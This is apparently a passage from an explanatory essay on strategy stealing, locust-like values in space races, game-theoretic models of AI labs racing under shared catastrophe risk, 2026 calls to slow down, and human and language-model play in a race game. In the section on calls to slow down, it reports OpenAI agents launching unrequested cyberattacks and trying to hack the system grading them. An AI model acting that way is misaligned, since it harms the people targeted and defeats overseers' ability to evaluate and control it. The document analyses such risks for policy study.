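A can still copy B and get an equal share, but it would end with less. Like the careful developer in the button game, it has to choose between equal influence and the outcome it considers better.

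The second and third rows illustrate a distinction that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew in a July 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition. Negative-sum competition gives everyone a reason to support an agreement that stops it. Strategy stealing fails when competition puts good values at a disadvantage, which can happen even if nothing is wasted. Carlsmith thought people too often confuse the two. He was optimistic that agreements could solve the first problem, since nobody wants the waste, but much less optimistic about the second.

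His main example of the second problem is a rival with *locust-like* values, meaning that it wants growth and resource consumption for their own sake. An AI that wants paperclips would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, because it could have made paperclips from the galaxy it burned, so it would agree with its rivals not to. A locust-like rival would gain nothing from such an agreement, because it wants to burn the galaxy anyway.

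The two-galaxy model partly supports this. B in the third row would accept a deal, because it puts no value on its half of the first galaxy. If A took all of the first galaxy and B all of the second, each would end with 1. A true locust also wants to burn the half it already owns. A could still offer it slightly more than 71% of the second galaxy to call off the race, save its own 0.21, and end with almost 0.79. But B would never accept an even split, since it loses nothing it values by racing. If B also enjoys seeing A's resources burn, the 71% offer fails too. An agreement can prevent waste that both sides dislike, but a rival that doesn't mind burning resources still has a bargaining advantage.

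Carlsmith admitted that locusts were a slightly unfair example, because he had picked the one kind of rival that wants what everyone else would agree to avoid. He thought it would be surprising if no values had an edge over good ones. But he worried that competition itself pushes agents toward locust-like values, by rewarding those who come to value power and growth for their own sake. Greenblatt thought the parties who would be negotiating were unlikely to have strongly locust-like values.

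Carlsmith's other examples include some of Christiano's, such as frail humans who need protection and values that are easier to argue for. He added that an agent which doesn't care whether its successors share its values saves the effort of making sure they do. An agent that doesn't stop to think might also gain an advantage by pursuing a cruel strategy it would reject on reflection. He also doubted that the success of liberal societies proves that decent political systems compete best, since a hundred years of history covers few of the possible systems.

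### What extra energy buys

Greenblatt doubted that a race would use up much of the available resources. He said he hadn't looked into it seriously, but his understanding was that a very small fraction of them could launch an enormous number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed, so using more wouldn't help. Dai replied with an argument, written by a language model, that a racer can beat a rival by going slightly faster, that the energy required grows without limit near the speed of light, and that racers must therefore turn almost everything they have into propulsion.

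The conclusion doesn't follow. A probe of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). This energy grows without limit as v approaches c, but the time that going faster could still save shrinks toward zero. The table ignores the expansion of the universe.

| Speed, as a fraction of light's | Kinetic energy, in multiples of mc² | Delay behind light over a billion light-years |
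|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 111 million years |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 10 million years |
| 0.999 | 21 | 1 million years |
| 0.9999 | 70 | 100,000 years |

Each further nine in a spacecraft's speed, such as going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light, takes three to five times as much energy and saves about a tenth as much time as the one before. Another reader made a similar objection, and Dai agreed that the passage was not conclusive.

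The trip takes more energy if the ship has to stop at the end. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Beren Millidge explains that an invasion ship can't count on anything at its destination to slow it down, so it has to carry braking fuel, which the launch must also accelerate. By Sandberg's formula, a probe that has to stop from 87% of the speed of light must weigh at least 3.7 times its payload if its engine turns mass perfectly into light, and about 64,000 times its payload with a fusion engine.

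Even so, the resources needed to send probes are tiny compared with the resources they could reach. Sandberg calculated that the mass and energy of a single solar system could send more than five million kilograms of probes toward every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light, if the senders could convert matter into energy perfectly. Interstellar gas also limits how fast a probe can practically travel. The gas hits a fast probe like a beam of protons, and would heat a one-meter cube-shaped probe to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light.

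When both sides fly as fast as they can, they can still use extra energy to send more probes. Sandberg compared these probes to lottery tickets and noted that they could use up any amount of resources. Dai fell back on the same point, arguing that a racer could gain by sending more colony ships and escorts instead of faster ones. His two-galaxy model works like this lottery because each side's share of the prize equals its share of the tickets.

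Dai and Greenblatt therefore disagree about how strongly shares respond to spending. Suppose A's share is xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). Dai's model is the case r = 1, in which spending twice as much as a rival wins 67% of the prize. If r is 0.1, spending twice as much wins only 52%. Two equal rivals would then each spend 0.025 instead of 0.25 and end with 0.975. Against a rival that spends everything, A would win about 43% of the second galaxy and end with about 0.90. Nobody knows what r is, but if Greenblatt is right about the physics, it is close to zero and the contest is almost unit-sum.

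### Whether good values slow a settler down

Carl Shulman had used the name "Locusts" for pure expanders years before Carlsmith's talk. On his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), he imagined them racing a civilization that wants to fill star systems with happy lives, and argued that this goal would slow the civilization down by almost nothing. Its probes would already carry huge amounts of star maps and technical knowledge, so instructions about what to do after settling would add perhaps a billionth to their data and slow them by about a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. If reachable space went on forever, even that delay would eventually lose them the race, because the faster probes would surround them. But the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends before the delay matters.

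Shulman's civilization also burns resources to gain speed, as long as this increases the resources it can eventually use. It stops burning them as unclaimed systems run out. In the comments, Hanson agreed that this would work for someone who controlled a large part of the initial frontier and was patient enough. Shulman answered that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a human.

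His civilization does better than A because it has much more to win. If the prize in Dai's model were 100 galaxies instead of one, A would also spend its entire 0.5, and both sides would end with 50. The two sides end up equal whenever the prize is at least two galaxies. At the other extreme, if each side already owned 50 galaxies and only one remained, a locust would spend all 50 of its own to get it, and A would do best to give up the last galaxy and keep its own 50.

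A locust's advantage is therefore greatest when the next prize is about as large as what the competitors already own. Dai suggested that settlers might face this situation repeatedly. If they can't compete by launching directly across the universe, and can quickly turn a star's mass into energy, each new colony will find tempting targets at the edge of its range.

Greenblatt argued that the race to launch is itself a danger because it could disadvantage people who want to reflect before they act. Shulman's probes could partly address this by carrying orders to wait for further instructions, which would keep the senders' influence flexible. Delaying the launch may also matter little. Sandberg calculated that, over a billion light-years, probes could make up for a year's delay by travelling about one part in a billion faster. But neither point helps people who want safeguards against locusts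 in place everywhere before anyone arrives.

The outcome also depends on what the competitors can see of each other. Sandberg found that if two groups start from the same place and everything is visible, the richer one wins the whole race. It sends the same probes to the same targets as the poorer group and uses its extra resources to make them slightly faster. The richer group therefore gets more than its proportional share, which gives the poorer group a reason to launch early and in secret.

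A weaker side can also win through a better plan. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group sets off at once for a destination 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years if it did the same, but only 214 if it first gathered resources from nearby stars. Sandberg called this a major strategic mistake by the richer group, because it could have gathered those resources first. The richer group would not have lost if it had copied the poorer group's plan.

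### Attacking a settled galaxy

Reaching a galaxy first matters little if someone else can then take it by force. Greenblatt expected defenders to have the advantage, because distances in space are vast and crossing them in time takes a lot of resources. Whoever arrives first could protect a galaxy with a small fraction of that galaxy's resources unless an attacker used far more.

Millidge's analysis supports this for wars between whole galaxies. An attacker firing a laser from 2.5 million light-years away sees the target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it can't reliably hit anything that moves randomly. A missile can correct its course, but even at 90% of the speed of light, the light from its launch arrives more than 250,000 years before it does, and the defender only needs to nudge it aside. An invasion fleet has to slow down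 in full view of the defenders. Sandberg added that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, which would leave an invader worse off than before.

That last threat doesn't deter an attacker who wants the resources burned. Greenblatt also acknowledged a weakness in his own argument, which is that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge attacks, so staying safe would mean giving them up. The risk of war could then reduce the total even if no war took place.

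An attack is also more tempting if resources are worth more when combined. Dai's example was using black holes to absorb waste heat from computation, since the entropy a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass. If value grows in the same way, half of the universe is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. Two equal rivals who can't share would then prefer a coin toss for everything, worth half the full value on average, to a permanent split. They would even prefer an evenly matched war, as long as it destroyed less than about 29% of the resources. If they could trust each other enough to pool their resources and divide the benefits, each would get half the full value without a fight.

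Greenblatt thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defense mostly has the advantage in space. He concluded that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, much less than Carlsmith's talk had led him to expect.

This calculation assumes a total loss if attackers have the advantage and no loss if defenders do. But nobody in Dai's model attacks a settled galaxy, and a rival that cares only about capture still cuts A's final holdings from 0.75 to 0.59. Strong defenses also make arriving first more valuable. Greenblatt's figure therefore also depends on his view that extra spending barely affects who arrives first. With r at 0.1, the same rival cuts A's holdings only from 0.975 to 0.90.

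### What prevention would take

Since a locust won't agree to stop, Carlsmith thought the usual answer would be to keep such agents from arising or from growing strong enough to matter. That could mean banning the creation of agents with locust-like values, or limiting space settlement, reproduction, technological progress and military power. He compared this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A power that could enforce such limits everywhere might become totalitarian, or it might merely be incompetent and end growth and discovery.

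It might also fail. The authority would have to foresee conflicts inside its institutions and keep its values from drifting, without freezing them so completely that nobody could learn anything. A civilization that had suppressed competition at home could also lose to locusts from elsewhere. Carlsmith accepted this, but guessed that no aliens are close enough to meet.

How much control is worth accepting depends partly on how bad a locust world would be. Carlsmith wasn't sure it would be worthless. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and outthink their rivals, and if any intelligent agent that reflects on itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. He still found it plausible that such a world would be very bad, and concluded that the best futures require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least from locusts, despite the risks. Greenblatt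 agreed that serious safeguards are necessary where defense isn't strong enough, or while nobody knows whether it is.

Sandberg's work adds a deadline, because groups separated by great distances can no longer enforce anything on one another and would have to settle the ground rules before they lose contact. He warned that using resources too early could waste all but a tiny fraction of their value, since the colder universe of the very distant future would allow far more computation. Even rivals who all prefer restraint could miss their chance to agree on it if the first probes leave too soon.

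## AI companies that compete for a prize and share a risk

Companies that race to build powerful AI are competing for a prize that only one of them can win, such as market leadership. As in Dai's button game, they also risk a catastrophe that would hurt all of them.

Economists have modeled races to develop new technology since the 1970s, but in the early models the research posed no shared danger to the competitors. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes such a danger, and its developers may sacrifice safety because arriving first is worth so much. Each developer decides only once, so none can speed up or slow down in response to a rival. Of two models from autumn 2026, one lets companies respond to each other, and the other calculates how much of their speed could come from the prize.

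### Racing ahead of safety

In the first model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability, A, is the total distance it has covered. A *safety threshold*, which represents things like the state of alignment research, also advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The danger doesn't depend on the other firm's capability.

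Until a disaster strikes, firm 1 earns profits at the rate e^(aA₁ − bA₂) and firm 2 at the rate e^(aA₂ − bA₁), where a is greater than b. Suppose a = 2 and b = 1. A firm that advances by 0.1 while its rival does not advance raises its own profits by 22% and cuts its rival's by 10%. If both advance by 0.1, both earn about 11% more. The contest for profits is therefore not constant-sum even without the disaster, though each firm still gains most by advancing alone.

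Two firms that start level at the threshold could race forever, or they could both *pace*, advancing at speed g so that they never rise above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as an *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster at which racing forever would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing rate. The firms' behavior in equilibrium depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

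| Effective hazard | With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 1/2 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Only pacing |

Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b), because each gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. When the hazard is lower than this, both firms prefer racing and would not want an agreement to pace, even if someone else enforced it. The public might want one, since these firms care only about their own profits.

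A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)a, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. When the danger is above the second cutoff, a leading firm would slow down for a while even if it knew its rival would always race. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)b, so it comes entirely from the harm each firm's progress does to the other. If b were zero, firms would race only when racing was good for both of them.

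Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but they can get stuck racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm starts at the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. If both race, the leader's expected profits are worth 0.345, in units of its initial rate of profit. Suppose the leader instead paces until its rival draws level. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing too and gets 0.340. If the rival joins it in pacing, the leader gets 0.370. Slowing down therefore loses the leader 0.005 if it fails and gains it 0.025 if it works, so in this example the leader should try it if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to join in.

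In this model, the trailing firm should hurry, because the leader is more willing to wait for a rival that will soon catch up. *Pause from behind losing heroically* gave the opposite advice, but for a developer who could not win. Here the trailing firm can catch up without adding to the danger.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favor pacing. But firms already far above the threshold would have to pause for a long time while safety caught up, and they would remain in danger throughout because existing systems stay risky. Beyond a certain distance above the threshold, firms keep racing, even in the equilibrium where they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

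### Hidden progress

Both firms keep pacing because each would start racing if the other did. This threat deters racing less well if a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A capability becomes visible to the rival, earns profits and creates danger only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival's response reaches the market. The rival can't go faster than speed 1, so it never closes the gap if the first firm keeps racing.

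For example, suppose that a = 2, b = 1, g = 1/2 and the discount rate are unchanged, and that disaster strikes at a constant rate of 0.9 whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Pacing then works only if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 units of time (one unit is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability), because a longer delay makes cheating worthwhile. With a delay of 0.61, when its rival's response took effect, a cheat would be earning 84% more than if it had paced. But pacing can survive any delay if the effective hazard is above the second cutoff.

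Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay by revealing progress before deployment. But racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is. Even if two firms can see everything each other does, they may still race because each expects the other to.

### Three labs and one prize

The second model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), separates the prize from the catastrophe more sharply. It covers a *takeoff period*, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A larger share gets the lab to the end of the period sooner, but leaves less time for safety research.

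If there is no catastrophe, each of the three labs keeps a stake worth 1, and one also wins a prize worth 3. A lab's chance of winning depends on how much earlier or later it arrives than the others. Each month of head start raises its odds against a rival by about 8%, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. If all three labs arrive a year sooner, their chances stay the same, so the contest for the prize is constant-sum. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all three, and Gan assumes that each lab contributes a third of the danger when they all work at the same pace.

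| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The labs choose separately, but a lottery decides the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for the labs together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the story of Elara-3 and Agent-4. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability, and chose the strength of the contest to make that their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be for companies to race this fast, but doesn't predict that they will. For some inputs, such as a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength produces the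 assumed speed.

To see what the prize adds, consider when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Waiting costs it r, because it receives its winnings later, and κ(N − 1)π/N, because its rivals' odds improve. Here N is the number of labs, κ is the strength of the contest, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Gan's values make these costs 0.25% and 2.5%, or 2.75% together. But when one lab of three slows down, it removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by slowing together. It therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general, that hurdle is

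Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, the labs would accept a further month if it reduced the danger by just 0.25%. Nobody loses ground to a rival, and each month of delay brings its full benefit. (These percentages measure the total hazard over the takeoff period, which is not quite the same as the probability of catastrophe.)

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

In the table, removing the prize's link to speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Making each lab count all of the danger it creates then lowers it from 12% to 6%. By this calculation, the prize accounts for 91% of the total reduction, so it might seem to explain almost everything.

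Taking the two steps in the other order gives a very different answer. If the labs first count all the danger they create but still compete for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, and that drop is only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as large a benefit before it will wait, and that also triples the effect of the prize. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

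| The prize's share of the reduction | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| When the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| When the contest goes second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

So the contest for the prize isn't always the larger cause. When racing is less dangerous to begin with, more of the difference comes from each company ignoring most of the risk it imposes on the others. Making the companies liable for that risk would then do more than making the prize less valuable, though both are ideal cases in the model, which doesn't cover how to achieve either.

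The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four, because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the danger.

One lab can't reduce the risk much by itself. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Its rivals slow down only because the restrained lab has almost dropped out of the contest. When it slows only slightly, they barely respond.

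Open source has a much larger effect. Suppose every lab immediately publishes whatever it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can then get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each lab's research also moves all three labs forward, so its effect on the danger is proportional to its effect on the arrival date, as it is under a common rule. The labs therefore choose the same slow pace that the rule would set.

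Real releases are less effective, as Gan acknowledges. A delay before publication gives the publisher a head start, labs keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The danger in the model is mainly that AI escapes human control. The model doesn't include people who use published research to do harm, and including them could make open source much less attractive.

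### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow down. His first reason was that AI was increasingly building its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

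Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek an international agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei called this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden progress.

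Leaders of other AI companies responded warmly. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. It also reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities.

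Holding back releases while research continues could make restraint harder. It lengthens the delay before rivals learn how far a company has got, so each has more reason to fear that the others are racing in secret. Holding back releases would still reduce the danger if only released systems were dangerous, as Fudenberg and Koh assume when they add the delay. But the OpenAI agents were attacking the system that graded them, which suggests that an AI can cause harm without being released.

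Amodei thought some forms of coordination would require government support, partly because competition law might forbid them, but Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law. Gan's model supports Amodei's view, since any lab that promised to keep to the slow pace would gain by breaking its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep such a promise without government support if the danger is large enough and they can see each other's progress.

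David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives for the proposal, and Fudenberg and Koh mention the worry that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. That may reassure the leading companies, but a rival who hopes to overtake them could object for that very reason. Trump refused to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which describes the race only as a contest for the prize and omits the risk of catastrophe.

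### "If we slow down, a rival will press ahead"

The usual objection to slowing down is a form of strategy stealing. People who make it argue that a rival is racing and we can gain whatever it gains by racing, so we should race too and keep our share. To test this, suppose each of Gan's three labs either races or keeps to the pace of the common rule. With his numbers, the payoffs are as follows, on the same scale as the stake of 1 and the prize of 3.

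| Labs that race | Chance of catastrophe | A racing lab's chance of the prize if all survive | A restrained lab's chance | A racing lab's payoff | A restrained lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | – | 33% | – | 1.6 |
| One | 39% | 96% | 2% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Two | 61% | 49% | 1% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All three | 75% | 33% | – | 0.5 | – |

The objection is right about the prize. When one lab races, a lab that holds back has almost no chance of winning, but it can match the racer's chance by copying it. Copying also raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.9. But it raises the chance of catastrophe from 39% to 61%, and that chance reaches 75% when the third lab copies the other two. Strategy stealing has then preserved each lab's one in three chance of the prize, but each lab's payoff is less than a third of what it was when nobody raced.

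In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable system matters, so a firm that starts level with a racing rival and copies its speed adds no further danger. In their example, the firm's payoff is 0.345 if it races and 0.267 if it paces forever while its rival races. But once both firms are racing, neither can make the world safer by stopping alone.

Whether copying adds risk therefore depends on whether the danger comes from every lab or only from the leader. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That is some evidence for Gan's version, in which each additional racer brings its own danger. But if the worst catastrophes require the world's most capable system, a company well behind the leader may add little risk.

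In both models, a company can preserve its share by copying its rivals, whether they slow down or speed up. Gan's labs have the same chance of the prize when they all keep to the slow pace as when they all race. Strategy stealing therefore gives a company a reason to match its rivals, but not by itself a reason to go fast. A company could promise to keep to the slow pace as long as its rivals do, and to race if they race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms sustain restraint this way, which works because each can copy the other quickly enough to stop it from gaining a large lead. Gan's open-source result is the extreme case, in which copying is instant and nobody can gain a lead.

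A conditional promise can't help in Gan's model, because his labs choose their pace once and never respond to each other. Real companies can see some of what their rivals are doing and change their plans. The objection may therefore hold for a company that would have to slow down alone and in secret, but not for one that can slow down visibly and see whether others follow. OpenAI had paused training on its most capable model for a little over two weeks before the calls to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down temporarily loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits if nobody joins.

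### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for four layers of control at each company: monitoring of what its models can do and whether they are aligned, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor that assesses it, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

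Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters that it was only a start, while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will use. Several executives at the meeting, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

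The accord also sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each lab gains as much as before by going faster. Audits could still lower the risk by making companies put more effort into safety. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit would be lost because the labs would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

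Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a somewhat more hopeful reading. Audits could help companies pace themselves if the audits revealed hidden progress to rivals, and regular meetings could help companies move from expecting a race to expecting restraint. But the accord sends the auditors' reports to each company's own board and doesn't require anyone to publish them, so rivals would learn nothing from the reports unless companies shared more than they promised.

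Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles, including outside evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced systems. Amodei still rejected a complete pause because he thought it was infeasible and would let authoritarian states build AI first.

In his first essay, he had hoped that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thought this was far too short. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement. Gan's figures are consistent with both views. The best common rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, which is a large reduction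 but still leaves the chance close to even. However, these figures don't independently support Lifland, because the 75% came from the AI Futures Project.

Amodei also defended Anthropic's strategy of competing at the front while trying to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admitted that this strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore leads its rivals to join both the race for speed and the race for safety, and that the safety practices they copy are still far from adequate.

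The two models differ on how much a lead helps safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, so a careful company has some reason to want the lead. In Gan's, any company can reduce its own part of the danger, whether or not it leads. Either way, a lead reduces the risk only if the company uses it to slow down, and racing for it adds to the danger in the meantime.

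## People and language models playing a race game

In the two models of company races, each company works out its best choice and makes it, but people under competitive pressure may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to act as rival companies. Both researchers later helped to run the same game with language models. The game draws on a theoretical model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who skip safety work move faster but risk a setback of their own.

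### The rules and what they reward

Two players each run a company. In every round both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment, and then each sees what the other did. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Each player also earns some money in every round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

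The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length is nine rounds. The player with the most steps wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each.

The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the fraction of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Tied players face the same risk, but a player who loses the race faces none, however many Unsafe moves it made.

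In any round, playing Unsafe adds 1.4 to a player's own payoff and takes 0.4 from the rival's, whatever the rival does. Like the smoke in the coin game, this harm gives the rival no reason to change its move, and only the contest for the prize can give it one.

The next table gives the average earnings of players who never change their move.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One always Unsafe, the other always Safe |
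|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | 109.4 and 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | 48.6 and 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | 12.2 and 5.4 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if both stay Safe, so the game isn't zero-sum. But a single Unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. If the rival copies it in the next round, the race is tied again and each player expects to earn 54. Copying restores equal shares, as the strategy-stealing argument predicts, but both players expect slightly less than if neither had played Unsafe.

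The loser of the race can end up with more than the winner. Suppose one player always plays Unsafe, and the other starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. The copier stays half a step behind and misses the prize, but avoids the setback. When the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, the copier keeps 16.6 units from a nine-round race, while the winner's expected payoff is about 12. Of the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared, starting Safe and then copying is the only equilibrium at that risk level.

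### How people played

The 340 people who completed the experiment were all recruited online. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. With a maximum risk of 90%, a winner who chose Unsafe that often had about a 50% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They also expected a person's attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% version later, so the difference between 64% and 56% comes from groups recruited at different times. In addition, 69% of the people in the 10% version were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference was no longer statistically significant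 after adjustment for nationality and other traits.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of what people did. The main analysis implies that someone who was equally likely to play Safe or Unsafe after the rival played Safe would play Unsafe about 70% of the time after the rival played Unsafe. This pattern also rewards restraint, because a rival who has just played Safe gets more Safe play in return. A promise to slow down only if others do would not work unless companies reacted in this way.

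However, this result came from exploring the data after the planned tests had failed, and its size depends on the method. The planned analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. It implies that, for players whose own last move was Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raises a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to only 57%, which could be random variation. The main analysis gives 65% for the same players.

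The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is even weaker. Being ahead clearly reduced unsafe play only when both players had just played Safe, and that result barely reached statistical significance. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to do so again.

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment can't show that such policies would work, because every player had a rival and competed for the same prize. They partly acknowledge this limitation.

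### Why the models look extreme

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
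|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two were Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 22% of the first five rounds across all risk levels, compared with 56% for people.

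Pham and colleagues call the models' policies extreme because most models repeated a few patterns of play. A computer program sorted every player's race into one of eleven groups, or into none, based on similarities in the first five rounds. People appeared in all eleven groups. All of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two of them, and 95% of GPT-5 nano's fell into three, in which players mostly chose Safe. GPT-5.4 nano was an exception. Its average was close to the human average, but it played differently from people, and about half of its races fit none of the groups.

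This comparison overstates how uniform the models are. The human sample contains 340 different people, while each model's sample is a single model playing the same game 60 times, counting both sides of each race. One person who played 60 races might also look repetitive. The models differed widely from one another, with average rates of unsafe play in the first five rounds ranging from 17% to 83%.

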